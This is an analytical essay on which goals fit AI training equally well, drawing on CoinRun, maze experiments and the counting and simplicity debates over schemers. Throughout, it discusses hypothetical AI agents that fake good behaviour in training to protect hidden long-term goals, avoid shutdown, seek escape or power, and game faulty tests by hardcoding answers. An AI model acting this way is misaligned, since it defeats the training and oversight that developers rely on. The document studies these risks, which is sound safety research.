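Random errors in the reward slow training down without changing which goal fits best. Suppose a sensor misreports success or failure in a random 10% of episodes. The reported average for a goal with true average R is then 0.1 + 0.8R, so the gap between the cheese-seeker and the corner-seeker shrinks from 0.020 to 0.016. Telling them apart with a margin of two standard errors would take about 3,000 episodes of each instead of about 200. More training can provide those episodes, but reducing the jitter from large updates based on small batches requires smaller steps or larger batches. If the errors consistently favour the corner, more data won't correct the wrong ranking.

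A developer could separate some of these causes by training two mice on the same mix of mazes, one that starts as a corner-seeker and one that starts as a cheese-seeker. If both end up as cheese-seekers, the reward signal is strong enough, and the developer only needs to find out how long the change takes. If each keeps its original goal, the corner-seeker is probably stuck or exploring too little, and showing it some routes to the cheese would help to tell which. If the cheese-seeker drifts towards the corner, the difference in reward is too weak to keep the better goal, or the reward is wrong.

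## How many goals fit the training equally well?

More training can weaken a goal that loses reward, but it can't distinguish between goals that call for the same behaviour in every training situation. If the cheese is always in the corner, an agent that seeks cheese and one that seeks the corner will earn the same reward even after a billion episodes. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call the goals that remain possible the training-compatible goal set. They represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world. A reward function belongs to the set if, in every state the agent visited in training, the trained agent's action is the best one according to that function.

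Krakovna and Kramar's definition assumes that training succeeded and that the trained agent behaves optimally. It also admits some goals that need not earn equal reward in training. For example, a function that is zero everywhere belongs to the set because it makes every action equally good, but an agent with that goal would have no reason to go to the cheese. If we leave out goals that are indifferent between good and bad behaviour, the rest are training-equivalent.

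### Why the set is so large

Researchers met this problem long before they worried about the goals of trained networks. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) tries to recover a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that already acts optimally. Any given behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions, which Ng and Russell call degeneracy. The behaviour does not determine which of these functions to choose, so they choose using two preferences of their own. They prefer functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also add a penalty that favours functions with non-zero reward in only a few states.

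Unvisited states are one source of the ambiguity. If a mouse has only seen mazes with cheese in the corner, a compatible goal can assign any values to states in mazes with cheese in the middle. This freedom has a limit, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out for unlimited data. Suppose a training maze has a side room that the mouse could enter but never does. A goal that puts a huge value on the room isn't compatible unless it also puts a large enough penalty on the doorway, because otherwise the mouse would have gone in.

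Features that always occur together also produce goals that fit the training equally well. Suppose the target object always has the same ten features (red, round, shiny and so on) and nothing else in training has any of them. For any non-empty set S of these features, the goal "reach the object with all the features in S" leads to the same object. There are 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 such sets, so 1,023 goals fit equally well, and an eleventh feature would raise the number to 2,047.

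A designer can break these ties by adding other objects. Suppose some training rooms also contain a worthless decoy that has every feature except redness. The decoy fits the 511 goals that don't include redness as well as the target does, so agents that pursue those goals sometimes lose reward. The other 512 goals still tie. Each new decoy that lacks a different feature halves the number of tied goals, and after ten kinds of decoy only the goal that includes all ten features is left. The designer needs only ten kinds of decoy, but has to think of the ten features first.

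Some goals tie because they are the same goal written differently. Doubling every reward has no effect on which behaviour is best. Neither does potential shaping, which replaces the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with:

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that gives a number to each state. If Φ is higher near the cheese, the mouse gets a bonus for approaching it and a penalty for retreating. Over an endless path, the discounted bonuses and penalties cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which the mouse's actions can't change. Goals that differ only in these ways agree in every environment, so they make the set larger without making behaviour more uncertain. Langosco and colleagues use Amin and Singh's distinction between this harmless ambiguity and the kind that matters, where the two goals would call for different actions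 in some other situation.

The harmful sort can be almost unlimited when actions have random results. Suppose a lever drops a red or a green pellet with equal probability, and the intended goal assigns each pellet a value of 1. A goal that assigns −54 to red and 56 to green also gives pulling the lever an expected value of 1. If the mechanism changes so that red comes up 60% of the time, a pull is still worth 1 under the intended goal but −10 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the probabilities differ between training and a new environment, for any expected reward one chooses, some reward function matches the true one in training and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. Smaller changes require more extreme values. If red came up only 51% of the time, it would take values of −549 and 551 to make a pull worth −10. Hardly anyone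 would expect a trained agent to have such a goal, but its training reward can't rule it out.

### The coin at the end of the level

The classic experiment with tied goals uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many different levels, but always put the coin at the right-hand end, against a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still handled the hazards well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward in training, and the agents behaved as if they had learned to go to the end. However, they missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have,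 so the coin may have slightly influenced their behavior.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably. Randomizing it in a larger share of levels improved this further.

"Go to the end" could mean reaching the wall or simply moving right, and these also produced the same behavior in training. Langosco and colleagues separated the two goals by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference to its estimates. So the policy and the critic had learned different goals that both fit the training, and neither was the intended goal.

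### When the agent understands its training

Unrelated goals can also fit the training equally well if the agent understands how training works. An agent might want there to be as many paperclips as possible in the distant future. If it expects training to change its goal whenever it scores badly, it has a reason to do the training task as well as it can. An agent that wants postage stamps instead has the same reason and behaves the same way.

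*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three families of motivation that would all earn the maximum reward in a simple model where reward alone determines which motivations survive. Fitness-seekers want reward, influence over the deployed system, or something else closely tied to being selected. Schemers want a later consequence of being selected, such as long-term power. "Kludges" are patchworks of narrower motives that together produce the rewarded behaviour. The table compares these three families with the intended goal and a single proxy.

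| What the agent wants | Why it earns reward | When it earns less |
|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | The designer gives reward for achieving it | The reward has flaws that other agents exploit |
| One proxy goal | The proxy goes along with reward in training | Training includes distinguishing situations |
| Reward itself | The agent does whatever it thinks will score well | The agent misjudges what will score well |
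| Long-term power for another end | Reward helps the agent to survive training | The agent sees a better route to power, or misjudges when people are watching |
| A patchwork of proxies | Each proxy goes along with reward in some situations | A new situation falls outside all of them |

The intended goal fits the training as well as its rivals only if the reward is correct. If an honest coding agent loses reward because it won't satisfy mistaken tests, training might change its beliefs instead of its goal, so that it still wants to please the developers but thinks they want answers written to satisfy the tests. One could distinguish this agent from a reward-seeker by convincing it that the developers don't want such answers. The deluded agent should then stop writing them, while a reward-seeker should continue for as long as it expects them to earn reward.

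Reward-seeking is simpler than the other families. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and the agent doesn't have to work out why reward is useful. A schemer does have to work that out, and it may also have chances to pursue its own goal at the expense of reward, such as copying itself out of the developers' control or making a deal with them. If the schemer mistakes a test for a real chance to seize power, developers may catch it and train the behaviour away.

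A patchwork of motives can do well if training uses only a few kinds of reward. An agent with one motive for passing tests and another for pleasing a reward model may never need anything broader. If training is more varied, the agent will keep encountering tasks for which it has no suitable motive. If it can still work out what would score well, training will strengthen whatever made it act on that knowledge, which favours reward-seeking or scheming over the patchwork.

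Without changing the reward, developers can distinguish between some goals that fit the training equally well by testing agents before release. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an "honest test," in which developers credibly offer an agent high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even though this reveals its goal, while an agent that wants to be deployed should refuse. Such tests therefore count against reward-seekers, but they can favor competent schemers.

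Some contributors to AI safety forums conclude from such ties that a sufficiently capable agent's final goal is effectively random. They argue that the reward such an agent earns depends on its skill and not on its final goal. Small changes to the part of the network that holds the goal then don't affect reward, so the gradient there is zero and training doesn't shape it. If they are right, a high reward is evidence only of ability.

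The argument doesn't cover every goal. An agent has reason to protect its goal by scoring well only if it cares about what happens after the current episode, knows that it is in training, expects a low score to change its goal, and has no better way to protect it. A mouse that wants only to sit in the corner today gains nothing by fetching cheese so that it will still want to sit there tomorrow. How well a goal like that fits the training still depends on the behavior it calls for in training.

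If training stops pushing on an agent's goal, the goal should stay roughly as it was rather than become random. Until the agent understood its situation, its goal did affect its reward, so training could shape it. Defenders of the argument reply that later training may replace the agent's internal mechanisms with more capable ones and lose the old goal in the process. This could happen, but they infer it from analyses of small networks that switch from memorizing answers to a general solution, and they admit they don't know how widely the pattern holds.

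The tie is unlikely to be exact. An agent that wants paperclips has to work out that pursuing reward serves that goal, which takes time and sometimes goes wrong, and many training set-ups penalize long reasoning. If each unit of reward shifts a goal's log-odds by 1,000, a loss of 0.005 would cut its odds by a factor of about 150. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that a schemer that only ever pursues reward in training might lose its unused motives and become a plain reward-seeker. So training reward gives some evidence, though weak, about the final goals of a far-sighted agent that understands training, and most agents in today's experiments are far from meeting all the conditions.

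### Drawing a goal at random

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the trained agent's goal is a uniform random draw from the compatible set, and ask what the agent would do in a new situation where it could shut itself down. Suppose the mouse can press an off switch or walk to any of nine cells and stay there, and its goal gives value to exactly one of these ten outcomes. All ten possible goals fit the training equally well, so under a uniform draw the mouse leaves the switch alone with probability 9 in 10.

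Their theorem generalizes this count. If shutting down is best under a compatible goal, swapping the value of the shut-down state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to makes staying on better, because the agent collects the shut-down state's value only once but can collect the other state's value repeatedly. If n states are suitable for the swap, each goal that favours shutdown can be paired with n different goals that don't, so at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown. The agent must be patient enough for the repeated visits to be worth more than one immediate visit. With a discount factor of 0.9, any cell where the mouse can stay is suitable if the mouse can reach it within 22 steps.

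Krakovna and Kramar list several other simplifying assumptions, including a finite number of states, no negative rewards, and no way back from the new situation to any state the agent visited in training. The last assumption separates the new situation from training so completely that the share n/(n+1) would be the same without any training. The proof also requires each swapped goal to remain compatible. By the argument about the side room, this can fail if the agent could have reached one of the swapped states during training, because the agent would have gone there if its goal gave that state a high value.

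The count also depends on how one describes the environment. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes this point about an earlier theorem of the same family. He replaces the single shut-down state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same reasoning implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the mouse's case, suppose the off switch led to 90 such states. A goal that valued one randomly chosen outcome out of the 99 available would then have a 91% chance of favouring the switch. Thorstad also stresses that avoiding shutdown is much less than seizing power over people. *Instrumental Convergence?* reaches a similarly limited conclusion. It finds that randomly chosen desires produce a bias towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires and having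 more choices later, but not towards the other means to power that people often list.

A uniform draw can't be defined until someone decides how to list the goals. Suppose the agent trained on the object with ten features meets a new object that has just one of them. If the 1,023 goals are equally likely, the new object has a 1 in 1,023 chance of satisfying the agent's goal. But a goal could equally well be defined as any yes-or-no rule about combinations of features. There are 1,024 combinations, and training settles the answer for only two of them, all ten features and none. That leaves 2^1,022 rules that fit training equally well, and half of them accept the new object. Both calculations draw uniformly from the goals that fit, but the second gives a probability about 500 times as high.

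Turner, who co-wrote the theorem on which the shutdown result builds, objects that real trained policies don't look like uniform draws from the reward functions that fit the training. His evidence is the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, which went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. In mazes unlike those in training, a reward function that fits the training can value anything, such as the bottom-left square, and the vast majority of these functions would send the network to neither place. Turner had predicted the network's behaviour beforehand by assuming that networks develop motives tied to the obvious things that accompanied their past rewards. In a new maze with 100 open cells, a goal cell chosen at random would be the cheese or the corner 2% of the time. If a rival hypothesis puts the probability of those two cells at 80%, a single maze in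 which the network heads for one of them multiplies the odds in favour of that hypothesis by 40.

Krakovna conceded that one generally can't predict behaviour in new situations from the set of goals compatible with training alone. But she maintained that one can still predict a tendency to avoid shutdown, because she expects avoiding shutdown to be useful for most of the motives Turner has in mind. Turner agreed that this tendency follows from the theorem's assumptions, but he considers those assumptions improbable, so he doesn't think the theorem gives much reason to expect power-seeking. He still thinks power-seeking is reasonably likely.

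Turner seems right about the draw. Krakovna's expectation may also be correct, but it needs an argument about the goals that training makes likely, such as reaching coins, cheese or good ratings. These goals don't all give an agent equally strong reasons to stay on. A mouse that wants the cheese in its current maze has a reason to avoid the off switch only until it has eaten.

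## What decides among goals that fit equally well?

If a mouse has only ever found cheese in the corner, its past rewards don't determine whether it will go to the cheese or the corner when the cheese is first somewhere else, so something other than reward must. The usual candidates are how many possible goals there are of each kind, how simple a goal is, how close it is to what the network already does, and chance. Researchers have argued about the number of goals mainly in connection with schemers, because a great many different long-term goals could give an agent a reason to scheme.

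### Counting goals

Carlsmith illustrates the argument with an agent rewarded for collecting gold coins within an episode. To do well without scheming, the agent needs a fairly specific goal. It has to want gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything in the distant future, as long as scoring well now helps to bring it about. So more of the possible agents that would earn high reward are schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

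Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. He doesn't rely on it, because it treats training as equally likely to produce each individual goal. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob chose a restaurant at random, the probability that he ate Chinese food is 10/11, or 91%. If he chose a cuisine first, and we have no idea which he prefers, the probability is 50%. Someone who finds the two accounts equally plausible should say about 70%, and that answer can't rise above 75% however many Chinese restaurants open.

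Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, the hazy counting argument. On this argument, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good account of why training would avoid them all. The number of ways makes the hypothesis worth taking seriously but doesn't determine its probability. A model could also, in principle, score well because it wants its developers to get pay rises, but Carlsmith wouldn't give that idea similar weight. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled.

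Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning gives a false conclusion about ordinary learning. A network that memorizes its training examples can do anything on other inputs, while one that learns the real pattern must do something quite specific, so by the counting argument training should almost always produce a memorizer. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible totals, so about 10^430,096,561 different tables of answers agree with every training example. Nearly all of these tables are useless on new sums, but real networks trained on this task learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

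Networks can represent bad solutions, which fit the training examples but fail on new ones. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to get the training examples right and other examples wrong. They found many such solutions, usually close to the ones that ordinary training reaches. These had nearly perfect accuracy in training but less than 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new examples.

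Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possible outcomes should get equal probability when one has no reason to favour any of them. They point out that a die lands on each face equally often because people designed it that way. The principle gives the wrong answer for the angle at which the die comes to rest, since dice almost never balance on a corner. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar point with Bertrand's paradox, in which a "random" line is ambiguous in the same way as a "random goal". The line is drawn across a circle with an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one randomly picks its two endpoints, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint.

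A commenter on that essay replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any list of possible minds, unless the list had very specific information built into it. The essay's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and answered with an example from biology. Only a vanishing fraction of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. But it isn't hard for a selection process to produce legs, because they are useful. Whether it is hard to produce friendly goals also depends on the selection process, so we can't infer it from the size of the list.

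Carlsmith replies to the overfitting example by returning to Bob. Suppose the town has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and we learn that Bob spent Friday playing golf. Counting venues would have misled us about Friday, but it isn't clear that we should now change our guess about Saturday's dinner. Similarly, the success of ordinary learning shows that training is more likely to produce some kinds of network than others. To conclude that this makes schemers less likely, we would have to identify the property that makes a network more likely and show that schemers lack it.

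This seems right, but it makes the count weak evidence on its own. In the addition example, people can check a count of possible functions against the results of training, and the count is wrong by more than a hundred million orders of magnitude. Counting also does poorly in the coin game. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it, although astronomically many stranger goals fit those levels equally well. Another commenter objected that these agents can't scheme, and that an agent able to scheme would fit every level whatever its long-term goal. The objection is fair, since these examples test counting only on simple goals and not on schemers.

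### Counting parameter settings

Gradient descent changes parameters, so counting goals matters only if it helps us estimate how many parameter settings produce them. Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that they count the wrong things in their overfitting example. Suppose a learner sees some points that lie on a straight line. Only one line passes through them, while a learner could memorize them and do something else in between in endless ways. But a huge number of programs compute the line, because a short program leaves most of the available space free for material that has no effect. Programs or network parameter settings that produce the line can therefore easily outnumber those that memorize the points. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues support this way of counting, since choosing parameters at random gave nearly the same results as gradient descent.

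An invented example illustrates the argument about schemers. Suppose a network's parameters amount to 1,000 bits, and a capable agent needs 600 of them set exactly right and another 20, the goal slot, to hold its goal. The slot can hold about a million (2^20) different goals, one of which is the intended one. If every other goal produces a schemer that earns full reward, with no further changes to the network, then parameter settings that produce schemers outnumber those that don't by about a million to one.

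A schemer also has to work out that scoring well protects its goal, and to watch for chances to act on that goal. If this takes another 25 correctly set bits, the number of schemer settings falls by a factor of 2^25. Settings with the intended goal are then 32 times as common as schemer settings, even though there are a million schemer goals and only one intended goal.

The result of this calculation depends on how many bits the intended goal needs (20) compared with how many scheming needs (25), and effectively not on the number of goals. Dividing the schemers' goals more finely would lengthen the list of goals without adding any parameter settings. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay called the counting argument and the argument from simplicity two sides of the same coin, because a simpler specification leaves more bits free to take any value.

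Nobody knows the real values of these two numbers. Hubinger says he would happily run the argument over the parameters of actual networks, but says researchers don't understand that space well enough to do so effectively. Critics in the same discussion replied that the claim that more parameter settings produce schemers than non-schemers is then empirical and could easily be false. Researchers can therefore infer almost nothing about the number of parameter settings from the number of goals without knowing more about how networks store goals.

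Belrose and Pope doubt that networks will have anything like a goal slot, a mechanism that could pursue any goal placed in it. Such a mechanism would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal, and would miss the shortcuts that come from specializing. The maze network that headed for cheese in some surroundings and the corner in others fits their view better than it fits the idea of a slot. If a network has no slot, then changing a few bits won't turn an agent with one goal into an equally capable agent with another, and the million neighbouring schemers in the example don't exist.

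Belrose and Pope go further and argue that the question of which goal an agent "really" has may have no answer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots, since both descriptions fit its evolutionary history equally well. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This removes the puzzle for those situations, but it doesn't let us predict what the frog will do in a laboratory full of black pellets.

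### Simple by what measure?

Once the count becomes a question about simplicity, much depends on how we measure simplicity. Carlsmith reports that Hubinger uses the length of the code needed to write down the network's algorithm. Belrose and Pope observe that if the coding language gives short codes to likely algorithms, "simple" just means "likely", and we can't use intuition to judge which algorithm is simpler. They prefer to look at the known biases of neural networks, such as the bias toward functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little. That bias should count against an agent that behaves well until a subtle cue indicates that it could escape.

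They also parody the simplicity argument. According to the parody, a preference for simplicity should lead to memorization, because a memorizing network could give the same answer to everything outside its training examples, which is about as simple as a function can be. Carlsmith answered that fitting the training data and then switching to a completely different rule isn't simple at all. His answer is convincing, since the network would have to store both rules and the boundary between them. But a schemer needn't switch rules in this sense. It can pursue one long-term goal throughout, and behave well or badly depending on which serves that goal.

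In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith notes that schemers can have simpler goals but must do extra reasoning. He thinks the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, but he isn't sure that either matters much. Both might matter more early in training, when a model has little ability to spare.

For ordinary proxy goals, the format of the input can matter more than any difference between the goals that can be put into words. Mice were more likely to pursue the dish when their input included extra copies of the grid showing it, even though the phrase "reach the dish" stays the same length. An observer who wants to know which goal is simple for a network should therefore look at the network's input before considering how the goal is worded.

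### Nearness to what the network already does

Reinforcement learning usually begins with a network that already has some tendencies, and these can decide between goals that fit equally well. The simple agent that chooses among fixed sub-policies shows how. Suppose the cheese is always in the corner, and the mouse starts by following "go to the cheese" in 2% of episodes, "go to the corner" in 1%, and "wander" in the other 97%. Cheese-seeking and corner-seeking each earn a reward of 1, and wandering earns 0.

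Under the natural gradient, goals with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other, so cheese-seeking remains exactly twice as common as corner-seeking while both replace wandering. Under the plain gradient, the score z of each goal rises at a rate of p(1 − J), where p is the goal's share and J is the agent's average reward. The commoner goal therefore gains faster. Working through the equations shows that exp(−z) falls at the same rate for both goals, so that:

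exp(−z1) − exp(−z2) = constant

This implies that by the time wandering has fallen to 1% of episodes, cheese-seeking is 50 times as common as corner-seeking, up from twice as common. The ratio grows even though both behaviors earn the same reward.

Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with Alice and Bob looks like a case of this. The model became Alice, who refuses under label B, although learning to answer correctly under both labels would have earned just as much reward. Its earlier fine-tuning had given it no character who answers correctly under both, so training strengthened a behaviour the model already had.

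Carlsmith uses nearness in his "nearest max-reward goal argument," which concerns more advanced agents. He assumes that when a model comes to understand the world and its own training, its goal won't yet be one that earns the maximum reward. Training can then raise its reward by changing the goal. If training makes the easiest change that works, the result will be the nearest goal that earns maximum reward. A great many goals would lead to scheming, so one of them is likely to be close to the model's current goal.

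Suppose the designer rewards collecting gold coins within an episode, and the model has learned to want round gold things within an episode. It loses some reward because it also picks up gold buttons. If its goal became "round gold things over all time", and it understood its training, it would have a reason to collect only coins for now so that training wouldn't change its goal. Dropping the time limit might be a small change. Ambitious long-term goals can also differ from a modest one by making the model want more of something or tolerate less risk of failure, so training could produce a schemer in many ways.

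One objection is that gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which has to increase reward, so it can't jump to a distant goal, even a better one. Suppose a model gives up 1 unit of what it wants now by playing along with training, and protects 20 units for later. If it gives the later units a weight w, it will play along only when 20w is greater than 1, which means w must be above 0.05. Raising w from 0 to 0.04 doesn't change the model's behavior, so it can't raise reward, and the gradient doesn't push w upward. Real models choose with some randomness, which would make the threshold less sharp and might let reward rise slightly with w below it. Carlsmith considers this objection fairly strong, but he doesn't rule out a gradual route, because a network has so many parameters that one may exist.

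Carlsmith's other main objection is that harmless goals are probably nearby as well. Training has been rewarding gold coins, so a model that wants round gold things is already close to wanting gold coins and could get there by learning to ignore buttons. Likewise, a model with a slightly wrong idea of honesty could improve that idea instead of acquiring plans to escape human control. The same applies to harmless proxies. If every gold object in training is a coin, a model that wants gold things but sometimes gives them up to satisfy its curiosity only has to lose the curiosity to earn full reward.

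This doesn't settle which kind of goal is nearest, because each harmless goal competes with all the schemers' goals at once. In Carlsmith's restaurant analogy, if Bob has ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of his house, the nearest is probably Chinese. If all 110 are scattered independently, the probability is 91%. But if all the Chinese restaurants are in one district on the far side of town, their number makes little difference. Schemers' goals may be clustered in the same way, because a model that cares only about the current episode would have to develop a longer time horizon to reach any of them.

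Carlsmith thinks harmless goals have a further advantage if the model is a tangle of habits and impulses without a separate goal. Training would then have to redirect all those habits from the current episode to the distant future, and perhaps build the reasoning that connects distant aims with present reward. Redirecting the same habits from round gold things to gold coins looks much easier. The networks people have examined do look tangled, so this counts substantially against the argument when it is applied to the agents we know.

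All of this assumes that the route training takes has a lasting effect. Carlsmith notes that if gradient descent strongly favors one kind of agent and has enough time, it may produce that kind wherever it starts. A schemer that arose early could turn into a plain reward-seeker because reward-seeking requires less reasoning, or a reward-seeker could turn into a schemer because schemers can have simpler goals. Nearness matters most when this bias is weak or training is short. He supports the argument with analogies, including a comparison to what evolution might do to human values over a much longer time, but gives no measurements of how far apart two goals are in a real network.

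### Colour channels and random seeds

Chance is easier to study, because one can train the same agent again and see whether it turns out differently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with more than 1,000 maze agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. They started from a result by Langosco and colleagues, who trained agents to reach a yellow line and then made them choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents generally went for the gem, which suggested a preference for colour over shape.

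The original mazes were flawed because the program shrank each image before the agent saw it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built small mazes without dead ends and gave the objects pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the network's initial parameters and training mazes.

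The researchers tested each agent in 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident in about 20% of mazes, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and were just as competent. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain the difference, because a green line, like a red one, has the right shape and the wrong colour.

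The explanation seems to lie in how computers store images. Each image consists of three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue light, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. Against a black background, the objects appear in the channels as follows:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | Line | Line | Nothing |
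| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |

An agent earns the same reward whether it uses the red or the green channel to find the yellow line. If it uses the green channel, a green line looks just like the line it trained on and a red line is invisible, so it should prefer the green line to the gem, and the gem to the red line. An agent that uses the red channel should do the opposite. To a human observer, the same agent appears to care about shape in one test and colour in the other.

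Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by training 100 more agents on black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly when offered a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference. Those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, less than the researchers expected. They also trained agents to reach a red line, which appears in only one channel, and then offered them a yellow line and a red gem. The agents again split about evenly, and the researchers couldn't explain why. So the channels account for much of the behaviour, but shape or something else must also affect it.

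Some agents were unlike any of the others. The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested each with 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when both lines were visible in only one channel. Each test used 1,000 mazes, so these differences aren't measurement noise. The rate of about 1 in 500 is much less certain. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90, and searching 11 tests for oddities will turn up more of them than searching one.

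The input format in this experiment allowed two ways of finding a yellow line, and the seed determined which one an agent learned. For an observer, the prior weight of a goal is then the share of training runs that produce it. Retraining can measure that share if the goal is common, but a goal that arises once in 500 runs would not appear in 100 runs about 82% of the time. A developer who trains a single large model sees the result of only one run, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider it infeasible to repeat their experiment with the most advanced systems.

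They connect their findings with underspecification, which means that the training data and the usual tests don't determine which of several different models training will produce. In 2022, D'Amour and colleagues showed in several fields of machine learning that retraining a model with another random seed can change how it performs on unfamiliar data without changing its score on ordinary test data. Sellam and colleagues found something similar in language models in 2021, including visible outliers on a measure of gender bias. The effect therefore isn't confined to mazes, but these studies found differences in performance and bias rather than in goals. The maze agents may also have been too simple to learn about shape as a more capable agent would.

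### The wording of the training prompt

For a language model, the prompt is part of the training situation, so its wording helps determine which goals fit equally well. Suppose a coding model earns reward by using a trick that makes faulty code pass its tests. If the prompt forbids such tricks, the behaviour fits the goal "do whatever passes the tests" but conflicts with "follow the instructions". If the prompt asks for the trick, the behaviour fits both goals. A model that has already learned to follow instructions may then need to change very little, which would favour "follow the instructions", the more harmless goal.

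This is the idea behind inoculation prompting, in which developers word the training prompts to ask for a behaviour they don't want to see later. They hope the model will connect the behaviour with being asked for it, and so won't do it when nobody asks. Because the reward doesn't change, "do whatever passes the tests" still earns just as much, and the method relies entirely on something other than reward to decide between the goals.

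### Measured and unmeasured tie-breakers

The evidence is much stronger for some tie-breakers than for others. Researchers have measured the effects of the random seed and the input format by varying them and retraining, and in the experiment with Alice and Bob, a model's existing patterns determined which of two equally rewarded behaviours it learned. For ordinary proxy goals, an observer can therefore base prior weights on similar training runs. The case for schemers still consists of arguments, and Carlsmith says in *Summing up* that counting arguments underlie most of them, including those from nearness and simplicity.

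Carlsmith's gut estimate is about a 25% chance that a model would be performing well in substantial part to gain power later. He assumes a goal-directed model, somewhat more capable than a human, that understands its situation and has gone through standard training on long and varied tasks. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Carlsmith's assumes a model that already has goals and understands its training. Even so, a more than hundredfold gap between people who know the same arguments suggests that the arguments don't narrow the answer much.

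## Does reward training of language models produce reward-seekers?

A flawed reward is the clearest test of the rule that better-fitting goals deserve more prior weight. No goal fits a correct reward better than the intended one. But if the reward is flawed, an agent that exploits the flaws earns more than one that does what its designer wanted, so the rule favours goals that track the reward itself.

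Suppose a developer trains a language model to write code and scores the code with automatic tests. In 5% of tasks the tests are wrong, perhaps because they demand an output the user never asked for. A model that wants to do what the user asked fails those tests and passes the rest, while a model that wants a high score passes them all:

fit of "do what the user asked" = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

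fit of "get a high score" = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 1

If each unit of reward shifts the log-odds by 100, this difference multiplies the odds in favour of the reward-seeker by e^5, or about 150. But the reward-seeker has to guess correctly what the tests reward. If it loses more than about 5.3% of the reward on the tasks with sound tests through wrong guesses, it fits worse than the intended goal. Repairing every test removes the reward-seeker's advantage, but only makes the two goals fit equally well.

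A model with narrower goals can exploit the flaws too. Suppose the faulty tests are of five kinds, each found in 1% of tasks. A habit of writing the expected answers directly into the code might exploit one kind, which raises the fit from 0.95 to 0.96. A model with five such habits has a fit of 1, the same as the reward-seeker. So the rule predicts that training will favour exploiting the flaws, and that models will do this more often as training continues, but it gives no basis for predicting whether a model will have a single desire for reward or a patchwork of habits.

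### The argument for fitness-seekers

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that training favours a single desire over a patchwork of habits because the desire applies in every training task. Training strengthens a pattern when it helps earn reward, so it strengthens widely useful patterns more often. In the example, each habit helps in 1% of tasks, whereas "find out what scores well" helps with all five kinds of faulty test and perhaps with sound tests. Unlike a schemer's goal, a desire for reward also needs no reasoning about distant ends.

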